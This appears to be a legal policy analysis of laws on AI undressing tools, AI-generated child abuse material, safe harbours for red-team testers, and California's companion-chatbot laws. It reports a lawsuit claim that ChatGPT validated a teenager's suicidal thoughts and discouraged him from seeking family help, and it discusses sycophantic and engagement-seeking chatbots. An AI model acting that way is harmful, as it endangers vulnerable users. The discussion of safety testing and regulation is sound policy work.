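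Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites, which direct people to undressing tools. A rule against linking to these tools would be too broad, because it would also apply to journalists who report on them and researchers who publish lists of them. A narrower clause could forbid directing people to such a tool to promote its use. That would cover a page that puts a "try it now" button beside a politician's portrait, but not a news article about the tool.

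They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which it already does in part. Koever explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result, which counts as a new system. This wouldn't help much if the person were anonymous.

A second difficulty is that Article 5 applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds an interface or other parts. A person who uploads a model trained to undress people in images, without a program for running it, could argue that he has not placed a system on the market. A developer who builds a website around the model would be a provider, but skilled users can run the model at home without such a website.

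Holding the original developer responsible would close part of this gap but have serious drawbacks. AlgorithmWatch warned, according to Koever, that liability for every conceivable misuse by others would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. The regulation takes a middle position by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, including as open source, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

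The choice of safeguard before release therefore matters. If the only protection is a separate filter that users can delete in a minute, the developer will struggle to argue that deleting it is a significant technical modification. A model trained without nude pictures is harder to misuse, because someone has to train it further first. But it may also draw bodies badly for artists and doctors.

### Undressing sites on the first day

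*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, a 2026 report by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, found that nine of the biggest undressing sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), the two researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. Eight sites removed some of her clothing and six undressed her completely without payment. The sites' only safeguard was a checkbox where users confirmed that they had consent.

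Because the woman did not exist, the researchers could test the sites without making a prohibited image. A site whose only check is a box to tick would probably have accepted a picture of a real person too, though its operator could in theory claim otherwise.

Mantzarlis and Shultz published their results on the day the ban took effect, so the results describe the market at the start of the ban and cannot show how well it works. Repeating the test after authorities have had several months to act would be more informative. The new test should also count visitors, because a ban can do some good by driving an app out of the main app stores even if its website survives.

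Which authority enforces the ban depends on the system. The regulation makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X would probably fall under the AI Office. An independent undressing site built on someone else's model would usually fall under a national authority, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts. People can complain to these authorities or go to court themselves.

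The fines may not deter small sites. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of one million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 70,000 euros, which it might treat as a business expense. A foreign site with no office or bank account in the EU might not pay at all.

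Regulators can more easily reach the companies that bring users to these sites. On 2 December the European Commission used a separate law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It said app stores are often the main way users get these apps. Shultz and colleagues would also impose duties on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. An undressing site can change its web address in an afternoon, but it would struggle to earn money if no payment company served it.

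### The US Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, applies at a later stage than the EU ban, when images are published. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to certain conditions. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers authentic photographs as well as fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture.

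Suppose a man uses a website to undress a colleague in a photograph and posts the result on a social network. The website's provider breached the EU ban by offering the tool, even before the man visited the site. The Take It Down Act applies to the man when he posts the picture, and to the network when his colleague asks for its removal. It does not apply to the website for making the picture, and it does not apply at all if the man never publishes it.

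The American approach does not require deciding how good a filter must be. It applies whichever tool someone used, including an altered open-weight model whose author nobody can find. It also helps a woman whose former partner posts a real photograph, which the EU ban does not cover because no AI system made it.

The main disadvantage of a takedown rule is that it applies only after the harm has begun. The victim has to find the picture before she can report it, and other people may copy it in the meantime. The deadline can also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, because they have only two days to assess a report and risk a penalty only for leaving a picture up. Providers that filter images under the EU ban have a similar incentive to block too much, but when a platform wrongly removes a picture, its author may at least notice and object.

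Shultz and colleagues point out that Britain also requires removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The EU could adopt one without weakening its ban. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually can't tell which program made it, so she needs a way to get it removed before anyone identifies the program's provider.

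## Bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and the need to test for it

The researchers who checked undressing sites in December 2026 used a picture of a woman who did not exist to avoid making a prohibited image. Developers cannot safely use the same method to test whether an AI model will produce child sexual abuse material, because many countries also ban images of imaginary children. If the model fails the test, the developer has made an illegal image, and keeping it as evidence may be a second crime.

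Where the law makes no exception for testing, a developer cannot lawfully test whether its safeguards work. Cleaning the training data is not a reliable substitute. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports early results from a team that includes the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles. After the team removed about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as children, the model could still combine that concept with others.

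The ban therefore deters people from testing AI to prevent the harm, while offenders ignore it. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, told Mithani that its staff would do more of this testing themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky.

### Britain's offence against image generators

Britain already banned abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not the AI models that offenders had adapted to make them. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders were selling such models for significant profits, and one web page linked to models that imitated 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, apparently up from only 13 the year before, based on the percentage increase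 in the factsheet.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to build or modify a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping someone to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, any director who consented to or connived at it is also guilty.

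A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the British offence covers a model file that nobody has built into a working product. The EU's bans instead apply to AI systems, so someone could argue that uploading such a file is lawful.

The mental element is less clear, because the Act does not say whose purpose counts. The words "for use for" exclude a general image generator that some customers misuse, and the factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But suppose a programmer strips every safeguard from a general model and publishes the result, knowing that some people will use it to make abuse images. He may be innocent if his own aim decides the matter, but if the obvious use does, much depends on where and how he advertised the model. The offence on child abuse images does not settle this, although Parliament did so for tools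 that make fake intimate images of adults. Under *Purported intimate image generators*, another section of the same Act, the test is whether a reasonable person, given all the circumstances, would consider that the tool was made or supplied for that use.

People who possess or supply a prohibited tool have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it, but they have to prove this. A website that stores a user's model is not liable if it did not know what the model was and removes it promptly once it finds out.

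None of this helps a charity that obtains an offender's model to study it, because the charity knows what it has. It could rely on a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, which is open to anyone, not only the police. But it would have to prove its purpose in court, and the defence covers only the offence concerning the tool. Any images the charity made with the tool would fall under older laws.

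### Authorised testers

In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to deal with the images as well. It conceded in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce abuse images. The bill already let ministers authorise some testing. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the amendment extended this power to cover testing for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and text such as advice on grooming.

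Sections 111 and 112 of the final text let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making and possessing abuse images and possessing a tool for making them. A tester may investigate whether someone built or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material, or whether it can be used for that. An ordinary developer needs permission to check what its model can be used for, since it already knows what it built the model for.

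According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. The Act itself does not name any. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned a group of experts to oversee data security, prevent leaks and look after the researchers, who may find the work distressing.

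Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual testers without going back to Parliament. The government argued that testers will change over time and that delays would leave gaps in testing. This division is sensible because Parliament decides whether the exception should exist, while officials decide which laboratory is secure enough to use it.

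The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the power to create the defence has been in force since 29 June. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under it yet, so British developers are in much the same position as before the amendment. The offence against image generators had not taken effect by August 2026 either. The government would do well to bring the offence and the defence into force together. If the offence starts first, charities may have to give up models they are studying or trust that a jury will accept their reasons for keeping them.

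The regulations will also have to settle what testers may do after they find a fault. The Act protects activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing, but it is unclear whether this includes keeping the results to improve a filter. The clause that the amendment replaced explicitly mentioned keeping information, according to the government's memorandum, but the final text does not.

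Testing under the defence is also voluntary. The children's charity NSPCC wants it to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. That would stop careless companies from skipping the tests. But Parliament could not fairly require every developer to test until they all had a lawful way to do so, which a scheme limited to a few chosen organisations would not provide.

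### What "without right" means in the EU ban

Point (bb) of Article 5(1), the companion to the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. In the wording Jarovsky quotes, the ban applies "except where a 'without right' defense applies under national law". The term "without right" comes from a 2011 EU directive that requires member states to punish offences involving this material when people commit them without right. For example, a police officer who handles abuse images under a legal power is not acting without right.

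Testers need this exception because the ban's mental element excuses only users who get an illegal image by accident, and testers try to get one on purpose. Testers and offenders have different reasons for probing the system, but a rule based only on whether someone meant to produce the material treats them alike.

In Recital 13 of the regulation's preamble, the European Parliament and Council list "red-teaming and evaluation activities" among the uses the ban should not prevent, if their purpose is to assess whether a system complies with the ban. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

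The recital is better read as an example of what national law may permit than as a guarantee that honest testing is always lawful under the AI Act, because the article makes the exception depend on national law and a recital cannot override the article. Even if the recital did guarantee this, it would protect testers only from the AI Act's fines. Under Recital 15, the ban does not prevent prosecution under criminal law, so a country that punishes every act of making or possessing abuse images could still prosecute them.

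The AI Act generally does not apply to research on a product that is not yet on the market, so before release a developer has to worry mainly about criminal law. Once the product is released, under recital 12 its safeguards should be demonstrably effective. A provider could therefore need to show a regulator evidence that it would be a crime to collect. The EU could remove this conflict by amending the 2011 directive to require every member state to permit testing under the same conditions.

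### Where an international company can test

Suppose a company has offices in two EU countries, Britain and the US state of Arkansas. The two EU countries are invented.

| Office | May its staff risk producing abuse material in a test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU country A, whose criminal law exempts developers' safety tests | Yes | The national defence also satisfies point (bb) |
| EU country B, whose criminal law exempts only the police | No | Recital 13 cannot create a defence that national law lacks |
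| Britain | Not yet | There are apparently no regulations under which ministers could authorise the company |
| Arkansas | Not safely | The state's law makes an exception for testing, but stricter federal law still applies |

Even if all the testing is done in country A, the engineers who have to repair the model may work elsewhere. An engineer in country B who opens an attachment containing the generated images could be guilty of possession. Germany, for example, punishes generating, possessing and distributing such material, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The testers could send written findings without the images, but the engineers would then have to rely on someone else's description of what went wrong.

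Moving the work abroad may not protect a British company from liability. Once the offence covering image generators takes effect, it will also apply to what British companies do in other countries. If a company's staff abroad obtained an offender's model to study it, local law might allow this, but in Britain the company would still have to prove that it was preventing or investigating crime.

A firm whose only office is in country B has none of these options. It can hire a tester in country A, if it can afford one, or release its model without knowing whether the safeguards work.

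### Federal law in the United States

In September 2025 no federal rule protected companies or researchers who tested whether AI models could produce child sexual abuse material, according to Mithani. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only organisation with federal authority to handle such material, so Thorn's engineers had to wait for outside partners to tell them how their own models had performed. This slowed the work.

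The First Amendment protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse images as speech, but not others, including faked pornographic images of teenage girls (Pfefferkorn, 2024, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*). Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has since become the best-known advocate of legal protection for people who test whether AI models can produce this material.

A federal appeals court applied this protection in August 2026. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, and with sending such material to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. The Supreme Court had recognised a right to possess obscene material at home in 1969, and in 2002 it had rejected almost the same arguments for banning virtual abuse images as the government made in this case. Judge Lee (2026),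 in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, held that these precedents ruled out the possession charge, though he expressed concern about applying them to images that look almost exactly like photographs of real abuse. The other charges were not part of the appeal and still stand.

The ruling is of little use to a company because it protects possession at home, while a company tests in an office and produces an image whenever a test finds a fault. The tester also cannot know beforehand whether an image will resemble a real child, or whether a jury will find it obscene, which depends partly on "contemporary community standards". Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law. The protection does not extend to Britain, which has no comparable constitutional right, as Gullon-Scott (2026) explains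 in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive in Britain*.

Some companies say they test anyway. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to Thorn's principles, which include red-teaming for abuse material, and Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts do this testing. The companies disclose little about it, possibly because they fear legal consequences. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises testers to copy the behaviour of real offenders "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". If companies follow that advice, their tests probably don't cover the material they most need to know about.

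After the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn argued in the New York Times that current laws fail to "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. She wants Congress to pass a short law with a narrow safe harbour. If Congress does not, the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute honest testers. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it stopped charging good-faith security researchers under the federal law against computer hacking. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but it could not negotiate one with every developer.

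She told Mithani that some people in Washington oppose a safe harbour because they think it would help big technology companies that deserve punishment. A well-drafted clause can meet this objection by protecting only the testing. A company that tested its model, found that it produced abuse images and released it unchanged would be as liable as before.

### Three ways to protect testers

A legislature can exempt anyone who does genuine research from the ban, authorise named testers (as Britain plans to), or leave the crime unchanged and have prosecutors promise not to charge testers.

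| | Risk of abuse | Legal certainty | Access for small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research exception | High: an offender can claim to be a researcher | Low to moderate: a court decides afterwards what was genuine | Good |
| Named authorised testers | Low: officials check them beforehand | High for those on the list, none for anyone else | Poor, unless an authorised body tests for them |
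| Promise not to prosecute | Moderate: prosecutors can refuse to believe a bad excuse | Low: a new government can withdraw it | Good on paper, but small firms have fewer lawyers to judge the risk |

The general exception, like any excuse based on motive, can be claimed falsely. An offender caught with AI-generated abuse images can say that he was testing the model, and either prosecutors would have to disprove it or he would have to prove it. Making the defendant prove it makes the exception harder to abuse but frightens honest researchers, who must trust a court to believe them.

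A promise not to prosecute is the quickest remedy because it needs no legislation. This approach worked reasonably well for hacking law, but here the possible penalties and the disgrace of an accusation are far worse. A federal promise also does not bind state prosecutors. Few general counsels would let their staff produce such images on the basis of a promise that the next attorney general could withdraw.

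Britain's approach is the safest against abuse, but access to testing could be expensive. Suppose fees and a secure facility cost £300,000 a year. That is 0.03% of sales for a company that sells £1 billion a year and 30% for one that sells £1 million. If 40 small developers shared one authorised tester, each would pay £7,500. Britain could make its scheme much fairer by requiring at least one authorised body to test for other developers at cost.

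Pfefferkorn suggests limiting a safe harbour to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This excludes the lone offender who calls himself a researcher, but he could still set up a company of his own. Registration before the test would help more, because a court can check a date much more easily than a motive. A clause could combine the two:

> A person does not commit an offence by making or possessing prohibited material in a test of an AI system if the authority approved the test in advance, the person works for the system's provider or for a tester under contract to it, and the material stays in a secure facility until the authority's deadline for destroying it.

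If testing required approval in advance, an offender could not pass off his conduct as an approved test after his arrest. The approving authority could refuse applicants with relevant convictions and inspect the facility without warning. Developers would know before starting whether the law protected them, and lesser-known ones would not depend on a minister adding them to a list. The approval would have to cover repeated tests of the same product, because a developer that needed a new permit after every change to its model would soon stop testing.

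The clause does not cover independent researchers who examine a model against its provider's wishes. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. An exception in criminal law does not remove those obstacles. A legislature would therefore still need to give a few authorised bodies, such as the IWF, the right to test products on the market whether or not the provider agrees. Those bodies could also study models built by offenders, who will never apply for approval.

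## California's attempts to keep harmful chatbots from children

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots (AI programs that act like a friend, partner or confidant) away from children unless the chatbots were incapable of certain harmful behaviour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026 he signed a replacement, SB 1119, which targets much of the same behaviour but lets companies comply by taking reasonable precautions.

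In its findings for AB 1064, the legislature cites lawsuits over the deaths of two boys. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had formed a romantic attachment to a character on a companion platform. Adam Raine, who was 16, had confided in ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit over Raine's death, ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, a ban on apps sold as companions would not have covered his case.

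### The wording of AB 1064

The bill's final text, in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), applied to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users. They could not offer one to a person under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
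- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or do something illegal
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of accuracy or the child's safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the safeguards against the other five.

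A chatbot counted as a companion only if it simulated a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations or preferences in order to personalise its replies, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excluded customer service bots, companies' internal tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

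According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, including the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. But an operator could have avoided the definition by removing one of the three features. A children's version without memory would have been lawful even if it gave a suicidal child dangerous advice.

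Until January 2027, the ban would have covered only users whom the operator actually knew to be children, which would have given operators a reason not to ask users' ages. After that, operators would have had to treat users as children unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

### Why a language model cannot pass a capability test

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it gives some probability to many possible continuations. Training and filters can make a harmful reply very rare, but they usually can't make it impossible.

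Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with children (an invented figure). That would be 100 failures in 10 million conversations. If the operator made the chatbot a thousand times safer, the expected number would fall to 0.1, but the chatbot would still be capable of the behaviour. A hundred such conversations are serious, and a regulator has good reason to want fewer, but AB 1064 gave operators no legal credit for reducing the number.

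The same chatbot could do better under other tests.

| Type of test | What the operator must show | Result for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The chatbot cannot foreseeably do it | Fails, however rare the failures are |
| Likelihood | It does it less than once in 50,000 conversations | Passes |
| Safeguards | The operator took reasonable measures to prevent it | Depends on what the operator did |

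An operator can also gather evidence for a likelihood test. Testing cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but about 300,000 test conversations without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it is below 1 in 100,000, if the test conversations resemble real ones.

A court might have softened AB 1064 by reading "foreseeably capable" as "reasonably likely in ordinary use", which would have made the bill a likelihood test with no numerical threshold. But the bill's findings made that reading harder to defend. They stated that safety measures become less effective in long conversations, so an operator could hardly have called a failure in a long conversation unforeseeable.

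The bill prohibited offering the chatbot, so an operator could have broken the law before any conversation went wrong. The penalty was $25,000 per violation, but like Illinois's ban on AI therapy, the bill did not say what counted as one violation. If the 10 million conversations came from 500,000 children, the total penalty could have been $12.5 billion, counting each child as one violation, or $2.5 million, counting only the 100 failed conversations.

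The item on validation was also vague. An opposition coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real. A kind answer puts the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. The coalition's other main example was weaker. It feared liability for weight-loss tips that a user with an undisclosed eating disorder might take as encouragement, but the bill covered encouraging disordered eating, which ordinary advice about healthy food does not obviously do.

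### The veto and the sponsors' case

The bill passed the Senate 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8. In his veto message of October 2025, Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the law keeps them away from it. The industry coalition had similarly predicted that pupils would lose customised tutors, translation tools and help with foreign languages.

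The bill's supporters had said it would leave such tools alone. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a page from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, lists learning among the benefits of chatbots and states that AB 1064 was "not going after these learning benefits". The bill's fact sheet, *LEAD for Kids Act*, said operators could serve children if they had guardrails against the listed harms. That describes a more lenient bill than the one the legislature passed, because a chatbot with good guardrails can still be capable of failing.

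The definition partly supports the sponsors. It would not have covered a maths tutor that remembers a pupil's mistakes but never asks about her feelings. But many pupils do their homework with general chatbots, which could have been covered if they had all three companion features. Operators could have removed one of those features for children instead of shutting them out. Still, with penalties this large and a test that no model could pass, some companies would probably have excluded minors.

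Soon after the veto, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office presented this as proof that the families who had backed her bill were right, in *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The plan excluded children, so it would put them at risk mainly if the age checks failed.

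### SB 243, the narrower law of 2025

Newsom had signed another chatbot bill, SB 243, hours before the veto, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) dates his approval to 13 October 2025. SB 243 forbids an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. The provision is worded like a ban, but an operator can comply by writing and following such a protocol.

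The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the other provisions. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against direct suggestions that the minor engage in sexually explicit conduct, and it must remind the minor every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

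SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". This is broader than AB 1064's definition because the chatbot need not ask about emotions or remember anything in particular. SB 243 also uses a capability test, but only to decide which products the law regulates. The operator of a product that meets the test has legal duties but can keep the product on the market.

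### SB 1119, the replacement

In early 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

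The enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. It must also follow a crisis protocol and assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, the operator must switch off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

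| Clause | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, all together | Human-like replies and the capability to meet social needs |
| Exclusions | Customer service, internal business tools, purely technical or research tools | Customer service, internal tools, game characters, some voice devices; universities and employers in their own settings |
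| Trigger | Chatbot is foreseeably capable of a listed harm | Operator fails to take reasonable measures against a listed behaviour |
| Self-harm, drugs, disordered eating | Covered | Covered, with clinical standards for disordered eating |
| Illegal activity | Any kind | Only where another item covers it, such as harm to others |
| Therapy | Unlawful without a licensed supervisor | Diagnosis and treatment covered, except by federally regulated medical devices |
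| Sexual content | Erotic or sexually explicit interactions | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material and simulated romantic interest in the child |
| Flattery | Validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Praise or flattery that is excessive for the context |
| Prolonged use | Engagement ahead of the safeguards | Discouraging breaks or urging frequent return, plus the default time limits |
| Penalty | $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
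| Lawsuits by families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with minimum thresholds for financial and emotional harm |

SB 1119 also covers behaviour that AB 1064 did not list, such as claiming to be conscious, asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, and helping a child hide how much they use the chatbot. Some of the bill's items are close to being red lines in practice. For example, an operator that offers a simulated girlfriend cannot reasonably prevent romantic interest and still sell the product to a 15-year-old.

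The drafters gradually replaced a vague word in the item on flattery. The June version of the bill banned "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them by their effect on the user's autonomy. The test in the final text compares the praise with its context, so a chatbot can answer the question about Santa kindly. Deciding how much praise a 12-year-old's poem deserves still takes judgement.

### How the safeguards test works in practice

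The 100 failures in the invented example would not by themselves put an operator in breach of SB 1119. A court would ask what the operator had done to prevent them. The operator might well have complied if it had tested long conversations, fixed the faults it found and watched for new ones, but probably not if it had ignored complaints for months. The maximum penalty for negligent violations would again depend on whether the count covered only the 100 children in the failed conversations ($500,000) or all 500,000 users ($2.5 billion).

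The law does not define reasonable measures or give an acceptable failure rate. The EU's safeguards test for AI systems that can make sexual images has the same problem. Independent audits should help courts by recording what good operators do. But the first audits of chatbots already on the market are not due until 2029, and operators with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares start-ups a large expense, but a small companion app with weak filters may go unaudited for years.

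SB 1119's exclusions are poorly suited to the debate about education. The bill exempts universities that offer a chatbot solely for educational use, but not schools, where most students under 18 are. A secondary school that gives its pupils a general chatbot may therefore count as an operator and have to offer parental controls and enforce the time limits.

The list can also cover harmless conversations. A 16-year-old who rehearses *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot will hear declarations of love addressed to Juliet. The chatbot is arguably not expressing romantic interest in the child, but a filter may not make that distinction. A capability test could have counted one such scene against the whole product, whereas SB 1119 lets an operator permit the scene if the operator's measures are reasonable overall.

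In other respects, SB 1119 is narrower than the bill it replaced. It does not cover a chatbot that encourages shoplifting, because general illegal activity is no longer on the list. Obscenity is also a narrower legal category than sexually explicit content, since it excludes material with serious artistic or scientific value. The item on romantic interest covers part of the difference.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets operators either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Operators must tell a parent, where practicable, once they know that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators must alert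 parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, so parents may expect more warnings than they will get.

SB 1119 appears to leave a six-month gap in California's protections for children. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the next year, but the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Unless another law fills the gap, operators will have no duty under either law in the first half of 2027 to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexual images from them, though the general suicide protocol will continue. The drafters could have avoided this by delaying the deletion until July. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the Assembly last amended the bill three days before passing it, so there was little time to catch such a mistake.

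### Supporters, opponents and a possible lawsuit

SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Padilla wrote the bill with Assembly members Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. OpenAI supported it and, in a letter to Newsom, praised the legislature for preserving access to educational features, including "responsible uses of memory".

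Industry was less united over the June version. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature made it less prescriptive, and TechNet, another trade group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243. Some child safety groups wanted a stronger bill. The final text removes the overlap, drops punitive damages, and omits a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no "unreasonable risk" of harm to minors. That duty appeared in an earlier draft, whose digest CalMatters (2026) reproduces. It would have covered dangers missing from the list of 14, but operators would have had to guess which dangers those were.

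Nobody appears to have challenged SB 1119 in court yet. A challenger could borrow arguments from the case against California's election deepfake law, because the 14 items restrict a chatbot's output according to its content. California would have a stronger defense this time, since American courts give states more room to protect children than to police political speech. An operator would also find it hard to argue that the law bans speech to minors, because reasonable measures are enough to comply.

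### A flat ban on chatbot toys

On the same day, Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 867, which forbids anyone to manufacture or sell "any toy that includes a companion chatbot" until 1 January 2031, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867*. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* says the law covers toys for children under 16, and cites researchers who found that AI toys would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. Children Now, an advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and the California Retailers Association was among its opponents, according to the California Legislature.

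Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies regardless of a manufacturer's safety measures and discourages the investment needed to make toys safer. The objection is fair, since the ban treats a toy bear that tells bedtime stories and has passed every available test the same as one with no filter.

Still, a flat ban has advantages for toys that it lacks for general chatbots. Sellers don't have to check anyone's age, because the toys are plainly for children. Inspectors can find violations by looking at shop shelves. A ban on toys also lets pupils keep the chatbots they use for homework. The expiry date limits the harm a mistaken ban could do, though by then the legislature will have to judge whether the toys have improved, using evidence gathered mostly outside California.

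The word "includes" will probably be hard to apply to some toys. A toy's chatbot often runs on a remote server, and a court would almost certainly count it as included, since the ban would otherwise miss many of the toys that prompted it. A plain doll sold with a phone app that speaks in the doll's voice is a harder case. If the ban doesn't cover such a doll, manufacturers can move the chatbot from the toy to the phone, where SB 1119's safeguards test applies instead.

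### Age checks and the federal GUARD Act

Every other rule in this group depends on knowing who is a child. SB 1119 relies mainly on an age signal from the user's device or app store under AB 1043, a 2025 California law. AB 1043 relies on parents to enter a child's age and does not require anyone to upload a photo ID, according to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*. If the signal is unavailable, the operator must make its own reasonable determination of whether the user is a child.

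An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections for children. Adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the operator actually knew that they were adults. An operator that instead excludes children altogether must still determine ages but avoids most other duties, including the risk assessment. That may be the cheapest option for a small company, so SB 1119 could still lead to some of the exclusion that Newsom feared from AB 1064.

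The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025, is stricter about age. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, with no exception for good safeguards. It defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like replies and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot is designed to do, it is narrower than SB 1119's, which depends on what a chatbot is capable of. The provider of a general assistant could argue that it had designed its product for work and study. But "facilitate" is broad, and a court might not accept that argument for an assistant with a warm personality and a long memory.

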